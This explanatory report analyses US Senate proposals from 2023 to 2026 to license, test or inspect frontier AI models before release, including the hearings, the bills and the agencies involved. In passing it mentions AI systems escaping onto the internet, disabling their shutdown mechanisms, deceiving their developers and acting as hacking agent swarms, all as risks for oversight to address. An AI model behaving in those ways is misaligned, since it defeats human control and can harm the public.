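# Licensing Powerful AI: Senate Proposals, the Problem of Scope, and the Design of a Licensing Body

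## What a license is and what a licensing body decides

A license is permission that the law requires before an activity starts. An authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it, or take it away. In the United States, people need one to practice medicine, sell a vaccine, run a nuclear reactor, or export certain technology. Since 2023, several senators have proposed requiring companies to get federal permission before they build or release the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

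AI companies cannot fully predict what their systems will be able to do. This raises the questions of whether Congress can require permission for such a technology and what the official who grants it would be vouching for. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, attributes the difficulty to how the software is made. Programmers write the rules of an airplane's autopilot and can trace a failure back to the code, but a learning algorithm produces an AI model by trial and error, and people cannot yet read the result. In one experiment that Hadfield cites, researchers trained a model further on insecure computer code, and it also began advising people with a disappointing spouse to hire a hitman.

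People draw opposite conclusions from this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, treats dangerous abilities that appear without warning as a reason to regulate early. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that if developers with full access cannot predict when their own models will state falsehoods, a government certificate of safety offers false comfort. That objection is strongest against a license that works as a one-time guarantee. It is weaker when an agency can narrow or withdraw permission as new facts emerge, though withdrawal comes too late for some kinds of release.

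### The systems in question

Most of the proposals aim at frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability of their time. Each bill defines them differently, and so do researchers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines them by rank, as systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 definition is based on danger and covers broadly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A model that trails the leaders by a year may still be dangerous, and whether a law still covers it depends on which definition the law uses.

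Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so lawmakers have often used training compute as a rough proxy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two thresholds that governments have adopted. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

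Training produces a model's weights, a huge set of numbers stored in what is effectively a single computer file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI, points out that anyone who steals this file has the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish the file, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download, run and modify it. An agency that later revokes permission can stop the developer from distributing the model further, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

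### One release under seven kinds of law

Suppose a company called Tarn finishes training a model in December and plans to sell access to it from March 1. Tarn's staff have noticed that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. What happens next depends on the kind of law in force.

| Kind of law | What Tarn must do | March 1, if the agency has taken no action |
|---|---|---|
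| License | Apply, show that the model meets a standard, and wait for a decision | No release |
| Registration | File facts about the model with the government | Release goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing | Run prescribed tests, or let a government laboratory run them, and hand over the results | Release goes ahead once the tests are complete |
| Certification | Ask an outside body to confirm that the model meets a published standard | Release goes ahead even without a certificate, if the scheme is voluntary |
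| Audit | Open its records and systems to an examiner, who checks them against the law or Tarn's own promises | Release goes ahead; the audit may come before or after |
| Power to block | Report whatever the law requires | Release goes ahead, because no order has stopped it |
| Liability | Nothing in advance | Release goes ahead; a hospital that suffers harm can sue |

Under a licensing system, Tarn can't release the model until the agency approves it, so Tarn has to make the case for approval and bears the consequences of delay. The agency could refuse because of the hospital flaws, or approve the model on condition that Tarn sells only to customers it has vetted. If someone discovers in August that a new way of prompting the model defeats Tarn's safeguards, the agency could suspend the license. Under a power to block, the burden shifts to officials, who have to spot the danger and issue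 an order before March 1.

Congressional proposals include both designs. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December there was also Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) contrasts it with the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft that would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

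The names of the other tools are used inconsistently. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish licensing from registration by how much officials deliberate. A licensing agency reviews and decides, while registration is closer to a formality that tells the government who is doing what. But they also point out that some "registrations" work as licenses. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before it agrees to register the product. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines licenses broadly to include permits, certificates, approvals and registrations. Its definition of licensing covers denial, suspension and revocation as well as the setting of conditions. A bill may therefore create a licensing system without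 using the word "license".

Hadfield's own proposal is close to the line between registration and licensing. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly suggested that developers file confidential details of their most advanced models: the compute and data behind each one, the tests they had run, and what they knew of its abilities and risks. No model would have to pass a review to be registered, so the government could not refuse permission at the start. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. When Hadfield wrote in February 2026, the United States had no registration system specific to AI, while China had one for algorithms and chatbots.

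The word "certification" causes a different confusion. Anderljung and colleagues use it for a voluntary scheme, which they expect to be too weak for frontier models. *Certified Safe* uses it for compulsory approval, modeled on the certificates that the Federal Aviation Administration issues for new aircraft designs. An auditor may work for the developer, a customer, or neither, and an audit means little until somebody has decided what to measure. Guha and colleagues recount that New York City, after requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools, twice postponed enforcement amid many comments and requests to clarify what the audits involved.

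### Four choices in every licensing law

Whoever drafts a licensing law has to settle what it licenses, which cases it covers, what standard applicants must meet, and who decides.

A license can cover a company, a training run, a release or a particular use. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required dominant technology platforms to hold an operating license, much as a state licenses a surgeon rather than each operation. Most of the proposals that Guha and colleagues reviewed would license releases. Licensing by use already exists. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, the earliest in 1995. An agency's job is easier when it knows how a product will be used, but a general-purpose model has no single known use. Developers also keep updating their models, and some updates change a model's behavior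 substantially, so the law has to say when an update needs a new application. The FDA has begun to let an initial approval cover a limited set of planned changes.

The coverage test comes next. This rule determines which systems, companies or activities fall under the law. It might be based on compute, on what a model can do, or, as in the Warren–Graham bill, on users and sales. The test matters because there are so many models. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, held more than 120,000 when Guha and colleagues wrote, and they warn that even a small fraction of those could overwhelm a registry. A licensing body would be overwhelmed sooner because it has to deliberate over each case.

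Lawmakers can write the licensing standard as a broad principle ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") or as a specific rule that names the test and the procedure. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improves. They reason that regulators can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate before they know enough to prescribe them. That seems sensible for supervision in general, but in a licensing law a vague principle gives officials wide discretion to refuse a license, and applicants cannot tell in advance what will be enough. Specific rules are also difficult to apply to AI. Carmakers' crash tests imitate common accidents, but Guha and colleagues observe that a general-purpose model has no set task for a test to imitate.

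A new commission, an existing department, or government-approved private examiners could make the licensing decision. The existing office mentioned most often is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The December 2026 proposals differ on who should do the examining. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organizations, which are private auditors with their own government licenses.

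### Licensing development and licensing deployment

A license can control either the release of a finished model (a deployment license) or the work of making it (a development license). Anderljung and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023 and argued for considering both. A deployment license resembles drug regulation in that a company must show that its product meets safety standards before selling it.

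They gave several reasons why that might come too late. Thieves can take a model, or an employee can leak it, before release. Developers also use new models inside the company, which is called internal deployment, and try them out on paid testers, so a model may be doing real work well before its official launch. And a company may never release a model, preferring to keep it and sell what it invents. They added that the regulator would also learn about new systems earlier and could adapt its rules faster. The SAFE proposal, a later piece of draft legislation, would address internal deployment by requiring testing before internal as well as external use.

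Approval at the development stage is less common than approval for sale, but it has precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites nuclear power, where a developer needs approval both to build a reactor and to operate it.

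For AI, *Certified Safe* combines the two stages into one process. A company planning a training run above a compute threshold would first seek authorization by submitting a timeline, an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof of the company's security measures. During training, the regulator and the company would draw up the requirements for release and the experiments to check each one. A model that passed would get a document setting out the legal conditions of its use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual approach. Companies would at first only notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval for it.

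An agency deciding whether to license a model's release can test the model, though the tests may miss things. Before a training run there is no model to test, so the agency must rely on forecasts and on the applicant's precautions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development license require protection against theft, a risk assessment before training starts, and a register of safety incidents. A developer can meet these requirements without anyone knowing what the model will be able to do.

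They would also limit licensing to the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the systems that existed then might burden developers, especially small ones, out of proportion to the danger, and they suggested subsidies for small companies. Their case for licensing therefore depends on evidence about particular models, and a supporter in 2026 has to show both that the danger has grown and that a lighter tool, such as mandatory testing or a power to block, would fail.

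### From bill to law

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate normally refers it to a committee, where most bills stop. A bill that reaches the floor needs a majority to pass, but in practice it usually needs 60 of the 100 senators, because ending debate takes 60 votes. The House must pass the same text. The bill then becomes law if the president signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Bills that have not become law lapse when the two-year Congress ends, and the current one ends on January 3, 2027. By mid-September 2026, members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiators might fail even to introduce a joint bill before the November election. As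 of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a license to train or release an AI model, although Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

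## The 2023 Senate proposal to license AI developers

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the company's products. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of the industry, also testified, as did Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Four months later, the two senators published an outline for an AI law whose first item was licensing.

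### What the witnesses wanted

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name two or three rules they would impose if they were in charge for a day. Altman wanted a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would check the results.

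Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pointed out that such a law would have to define what it regulated, and asked Altman for a definition. Altman said the easiest threshold would be based on training compute, though officials would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, and improvised two examples: helping to create new biological agents, and persuading or manipulating people. The second example is broad and might have covered products already on the market, since Marcus had told the senators about research in which chatbots shifted their users' opinions.

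Altman did not intend that. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for anything so vast, and that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman agreed that current models did not require a licensing agency. He wanted one for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

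Marcus modeled his proposal on drug regulation. Before releasing a product to 100 million people, a company would have to make a "safety case", explaining to qualified outside scientists why the benefits outweighed the harms. An agency would monitor products after release and could order a recall. Marcus thought releases to a million or even 10 million people could go ahead, since they might expose problems while there was still time to act. That reasoning makes more sense for bad medical advice, which does more damage as more people receive it, than for help with a biological weapon, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

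Montgomery disagreed with both about what to regulate. IBM wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, most strictly where the stakes were highest, rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether Congress should set up an agency, Montgomery answered, "I don't think so." Asked whether companies should need a license to produce these tools, Montgomery said, "some of them, potentially, yes." Montgomery was concerned about delay, because existing regulators already had authority in their fields and could act on present harms.

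### What the senators doubted

Graham compared AI licensing to nuclear licensing. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an AI company that could lose its license would have a reason to behave. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont had also concluded that Congress needed an agency, because it could not keep up with technology by itself. Two days later, he and Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023), a bill to create a federal body to oversee digital platforms.

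Other senators doubted that the government could do the job. Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, asked which existing agency could meet the challenge and said he was not sure Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise. When Chris Coons of Delaware said that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, Montgomery agreed, which weakened IBM's case for relying on them. Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them."

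Most of that expertise was in the companies. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. An agency that recruits from the industry, or on its advice, may come to share the industry's views, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people who suffered harm sue AI companies in federal court instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that it was unclear how existing law applied to harms such as mass-produced misinformation. Both objections have merit, because licensing depends on the quality of the people who grant the licenses, and a lawsuit requires a plaintiff who has already been injured.

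### The framework, clause by clause

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on September 8, 2023. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal called it the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections. The framework combined the agency discussed for most of the hearing with the lawsuits Hawley preferred. The licensing section of the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal is only five sentences long, and almost every phrase raises a question.

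The framework would require a company to register if it develops a "sophisticated general-purpose" model, for which the senators gave GPT-4 as their example, or a model that people use in "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. The first test resembles Altman's idea, except that Altman wanted licenses for future systems and GPT-4 was already on sale. The second is closer to IBM's, but IBM wanted rules for the use itself, while the framework puts the duty on the developer, who may not control the use. If a small company published a model that matches photographs and a police department later used it to identify suspects, the developer might then need a license because of the department's decision. Lawyers also disagreed about which companies the senators meant. *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the new body as overseeing companies that "use AI", which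 would include the police department and much of the economy.

To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and reporting of adverse incidents. These conditions cover how a company runs itself, and the senators did not require any model to pass a test. A company whose testers found a serious danger could therefore release the model and still say that it maintained a testing program. It might then face a lawsuit, since the next part of the framework would make AI companies liable for harm. Altman had gone further in May, proposing tests that a model must pass.

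The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, that phrase covers only applicants, and the senators did not mention auditing companies that already held a license. They probably meant both, since incident reports are of little use if the body cannot investigate them.

The licensing body would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. Blumenthal had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years. State attorneys general could enforce the rules if the federal body were weak or captured by industry, but a company might face several who disagree about what "risk management" requires.

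Staff would be subject to "strong" conflict-of-interest rules against capture and the revolving door, meaning the movement of people between an agency and the companies it regulates. These rules address Hawley's complaint in May but make Blumenthal's problem harder to solve, because if they bar anyone with recent ties to an AI company, the body would lose many of the people who understand the models.

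The framework would also have the body track advances in AI and their effects on the economy, including the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal had called his biggest nightmare. The body would run a public database of models and serious incidents.

The senators used "register" and "license" for the same duty. Under a heading about a licensing regime, they wrote that companies would "register" with the body. They then made registration of information one of the "licensing requirements" and, in the next sentence, referred to companies seeking licenses. A company has to wait for a decision only if it needs a license, but the senators never said that a developer must have approval before training or releasing a model. A later drafter could have turned their five sentences into a strict license for each release or a filing requirement with audits.

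They also set no measurable threshold for "sophisticated", no standard for refusing an application, and no procedure for revoking a license. They named no agency and gave no budget. An outline can leave such things for later, but Ossoff, Hirono and Coons had raised these questions in May, and the answers determine most of what a licensing law does in practice. CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies emerging technology, said Congress would have to define the framework's key terms before anyone could license AI developers properly.

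### Licensing by size: the Graham–Warren bill

On July 27, six weeks before the framework, Graham and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts introduced a much more detailed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023). The Office of Senator Warren's *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023) presents it as a way to control companies like Facebook, Google and Amazon, and AI was not the bill's main subject.

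| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Graham–Warren bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models used in high-risk situations | Operators of "dominant" digital platforms, above set numbers of users and a set financial size |
| What an applicant must have | Four safety programs | A platform that the commission has designated as dominant |
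| Grounds for refusal | None given | A threat to national security, for foreign applicants |
| Grounds for revocation | None given | Repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct that did significant harm and that the operator has not addressed |
| Licensing body | An unnamed independent body | An office inside a new commission |
| Budget | None given | $500 million a year |

To be covered by the bill, a platform owned by a publicly traded company needed at least 50 million monthly users in the United States or 100,000 business users. It also needed either a billion users worldwide or an owner with more than $550 billion in US sales or market value. Private companies faced lower thresholds, starting at 25 million US users. Anna Lenhart, a former congressional technology adviser, thought the definition of a platform would probably cover generative AI tools because it included services that let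 people query a large volume of information. But Lenhart (2023) explained in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* that smaller companies offering such tools would not need a license, though they would still owe their users a duty of care under the bill's privacy rules.

Graham had told Altman in May that an AI license should work like a nuclear reactor's, but under this bill the licensing office "shall grant" a license to every designated platform. Officials would not examine the product first. The license existed so that the commission could revoke it and bar the company from operating in the United States. The company would first have up to 180 days to answer a petition for revocation, the commission would have another 180 days to rule, and the revocation would take effect a year later, or later still if the company went to court. A commission seems very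 unlikely to do this to a company that tens of millions of people use every day, so fines of up to 15 percent of annual revenue would probably have mattered more.

A company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do, though it is easy to measure. This bill would have required a license for a giant shopping site with no advanced AI, but not for a laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers.

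### Would licenses protect the leading companies?

Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever before coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." Critics thought OpenAI favored licensing because it could afford the necessary lawyers and testers more easily than its next competitor could. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, soon made a similar call.

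Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that if only a handful of licensed companies could build the best models, thousands of applications would depend on each one, and a security flaw in one model would expose every application built on it. A job applicant rejected by one screening model might be rejected by every employer that used it. The companies would also have great influence over what people can say through AI and what they come to believe, and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded the lobbying for licenses as itself a form of regulatory capture.

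They also thought a license would be impossible to enforce, because malicious developers would ignore it and training kept getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of mid-2023, took 60 days on 384 chips, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million at the rental prices they quoted, but they put the real cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. Governments would need to monitor data centers worldwide, increasingly closely, to catch everyone who could afford that.

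These two arguments are in tension, because if anyone can train a powerful model and ignore the law, the law will not restrict AI development to a few companies. Both can be partly true if honest small developers quit while dishonest ones continue, which would be the worst result. Its likelihood depends on where Congress sets the threshold for requiring a license.

Altman answered the competition argument by calling for a high licensing threshold. He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Startups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would work under lighter rules. He also told Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that very few companies could afford to train the most advanced models, and that a small number is easier to watch. On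 this view, the price of computing has already concentrated the industry, so licensing would not be the cause. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but a startup that could never afford a frontier training run loses little when a law makes such runs harder.

Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that a high threshold might be more feasible, but said it would help for "at most" a few years, after which too many people could afford to train models above it. That seems right for any fixed level of ability. The value of a few years' delay depends on the danger. The delay would be quite useful if it gave software companies time to fix flaws that a new model can find, but of very little use if nobody took advantage of it.

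The narrow-scope reply works better for Altman's proposal than for the framework. The framework's second coverage test has no minimum size, so a startup with a modest facial-recognition model would have needed a license, just as OpenAI would have. Supporters could have answered the competition objection by dropping that test and setting a high threshold in the first. The Graham–Warren bill avoided the problem by licensing only very large companies. Lenhart credited it for that but regretted that it did not sort technologies by risk.

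The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, defended open-source developers. EFF's *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned that a commission with licensing power would probably leave AI development to Big Tech. It also argued that open models widen the pool of people who understand AI, and that closed systems are much harder to audit, even for the government. A high threshold would exempt most open-source projects, but not a rich company that wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model. A regulator has the strongest reason to decide beforehand in that case, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published.

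EFF's main objection was that licensing regulates developers, while the harm comes when an employer, a landlord or a court relies on a bad automated decision. It wanted Congress to regulate those decisions instead. This is close to IBM's position, and it is persuasive for hiring or housing, because the employer is easy to find and the law already governs what employers do. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Hirono pointed out to Montgomery that the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and that a rule about uses has to tell the two apart. The difficulty is greater with biological weapons, because that use is already a crime and the criminal will not comply with a licensing rule either. The developer may be the only party able to prevent that use.

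Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI could cause harm on that scale. EFF rejected the idea that the country needs AI regulation to avoid a catastrophe. If EFF is right, rules about how AI is used cover most of what matters. Altman told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Someone who agrees with Altman can accept everything EFF says about hiring and housing and still want a few models to require a license.

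Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief from the university's institute for human-centered AI and its RegLab, raised more practical objections. It warned that a single AI regulator would overlap with the many agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields, and that phrases like "dangerous capabilities" would need to be defined. The brief recommended incident reports and outside audits under government supervision, which would let officials learn about the risks without a large new staff. The Senate framework also asked for incident reports, but it assigned audits to the oversight body itself. Congress could have taken a more cautious approach by starting with the brief's two measures and postponing licensing until it knew more. Brookings, by contrast, argued that licensing alone was not enough, especially if it covered only models above a certain scale.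 A licensing law narrow enough to satisfy people worried about competition would leave many everyday harms to other laws.

### What became of the framework

Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, and CSET cited news reports that the framework would become the basis of a bill. In September 2024, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as proposed. The Graham–Warren bill went to the Judiciary Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress has enacted neither licensing proposal, and a new AI bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 focused on testing advanced systems before release.

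## Senate bills that require testing or access before release

After 2023, senators who wanted federal oversight of frontier models mostly stopped proposing licenses. Their bills instead required developers to submit a model for testing, or give the government a copy, before release. Such a requirement can still work like a license if the developer must wait for a decision and an official can block the release based on the results.

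The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an early example, kept much of the licensing idea. Mitt Romney of Utah and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to design a standard evaluation. Anyone who wanted to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to run the evaluation and submit the results. The office could then have opened a review, to be finished within 90 days, and prohibited release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The company would have received an explanation and could have asked for a second review.

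The 2023 framework had given no ground for refusing an application. Romney's bill gave one, which was the danger a model posed, measured against the harm a person could do without it. A model that only repeated textbook chemistry would have passed. The office could not demand tests for other kinds of risk, so it would have had no ground to stop a model that deceived its developers but was no help with weapons. Because the office could choose which models to review, the bill amounted to a power to block models, with a compulsory test attached. It lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

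### The Energy Department's testing program

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced on September 29, 2025, drops the power to prohibit a dangerous model. It would give the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems. Developers would have to participate and, on request, hand over the materials the program needs, which may include the code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the system. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying. Violators of either rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

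An advanced system is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's rescinded order. The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution needs the same votes as an ordinary bill, and the president's signature. This requirement gives small developers some protection against an agency expanding its own reach. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the program wouldn't cover those models until Congress approved a new definition.

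The duty to participate applies to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for commercial use, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". The department could therefore ask for data and design documents before there was a model to test. The ban on deployment is narrower. It covers only giving access to someone outside the company, whether by selling the model or publishing its weights. A company could use an untested model internally for as long as it liked, provided it answered the department's requests.

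Under S. 2938, the department could not reject a model for being dangerous. If its testers found that a system could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, they would give the developer a formal report identifying the risk and recommending safeguards. Once the developer had participated in the testing, nothing in the bill would stop it from releasing the system the next day.

Officials might have more power than that in practice, since the bill neither defines participation nor limits how long the tests may take. If the department decided that a developer does not count as having participated until testing is finished, every release would have to wait, and a long enough delay would have the effect of a refusal. Repeated requests for more data could do the same. A developer could answer that the bill only requires the program to "offer" testing, which suggests that parts of it are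 optional. A court would have to settle the point, and a company facing penalties of $1 million a day might prefer to wait rather than risk losing the case.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog commentary on the bill, reached a similar conclusion. It noted that the bill gives the department no regulatory authority over developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties makes it "a de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into active regulation. It also noted that the bill provides no new money, which makes delay more likely unless the department tests less thoroughly.

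The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines so broadly that the results might be hard to use. One kind of incident is a loss of control, which includes any scenario where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, as every chatbot sometimes does. A model that disables its own shutdown mechanism would count, but so would one that replies in English after a user asks for French. This breadth matters little while the findings only go into reports, but it would be a serious problem if Congress later copied the definition into a licensing standard.

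The bill is partly meant to prepare for a permanent law. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to recommend a system of federal oversight, including standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements". The plan would also have to cover monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and whether a new agency is needed. The program would have to develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people in most fields and could modify itself to escape control. The options the bill names include "potential nationalization". The secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

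In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing before gathering evidence. S. 2938 would gather evidence first, which is sensible if Congress has time to wait. The first plan under the bill would have to rest on about nine months of testing, since the department could take the first 90 days to set up the program.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists two cosponsors and no floor debate. In September 2026, after several current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees had publicly warned of existential risks from their companies' products, the sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

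The leaders showed little interest. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which ran past the November election. President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax.

The program could still pass as part of a larger bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has drafted a much larger one, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, with 17 titles on subjects from chatbots to copyright. One title has the same two headings as the core of S. 2938, an obligation to participate and an advanced AI evaluation program. A package this large gives more senators reasons to support or oppose it.

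### Warner's 21 days of access

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, chose a different agency and coverage test for S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, part of a package he announced in July 2026. The bill would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect government systems. Its AI Security Center would receive the model's weights and the software needed to run them, so its staff could study the model directly instead of sending it questions through the company's website.

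The bill covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. It sets no compute threshold. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would develop and periodically reassess the evaluations used to determine what counts as high performance, so coverage could keep up with the technology without a new act of Congress. The drawback is that a developer needs to know more than three weeks before launch whether the law covers its model, and the answer depends on evaluations that may change.

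The heads of NIST, the NSA, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the federal cybersecurity agency would each choose at least one board member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some affiliated with AI developers. Members could not take part in decisions that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. That rule is easy to apply to a contract but harder with a general test for dangerous abilities, since almost any version of the test would help some companies and burden others.

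During the 21 days, the NSA would examine the model in private and also run a secure testing environment where operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could see what the model does to their systems before its public release. An electric utility might find that the model can break into its control software, and start fixing the flaw. This testing may be the most useful part of the bill, because it helps even if the developer changes nothing. Three weeks is a short time to repair software that runs power plants, but it is better than learning about the flaw on release day.

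Afterward, the NSA would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", and the company could ignore it. Sen. Warner's office (2026) described the bill as establishing "a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment. The description is accurate, but no model would have to pass a test there. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) called the bill a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The firm noted that a company could release its model before the NSA had finished, and that the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over the results. The bill still goes further than the June 2026 executive order the firm compared it with, which lets companies choose whether to submit their models.

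The penalty clause would give the NSA something close to a veto when a company delivers its model's weights late. A company that fails to provide access on time is fined at least $100,000 for each day its model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". The bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue that guidance, so the fines could continue until it does. A company that delivers the weights on time has broken no rule, even if the guidance never arrives.

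The attorney general would first have to give the company seven days to correct the violation, which the company could do by taking the model off the market and giving the NSA access. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do that quickly, but one that has published the weights may have no way to comply. The daily fine might not apply either, since it covers only the time that a model "controlled by that person" remains available, and a court could find that nobody controls downloaded copies.

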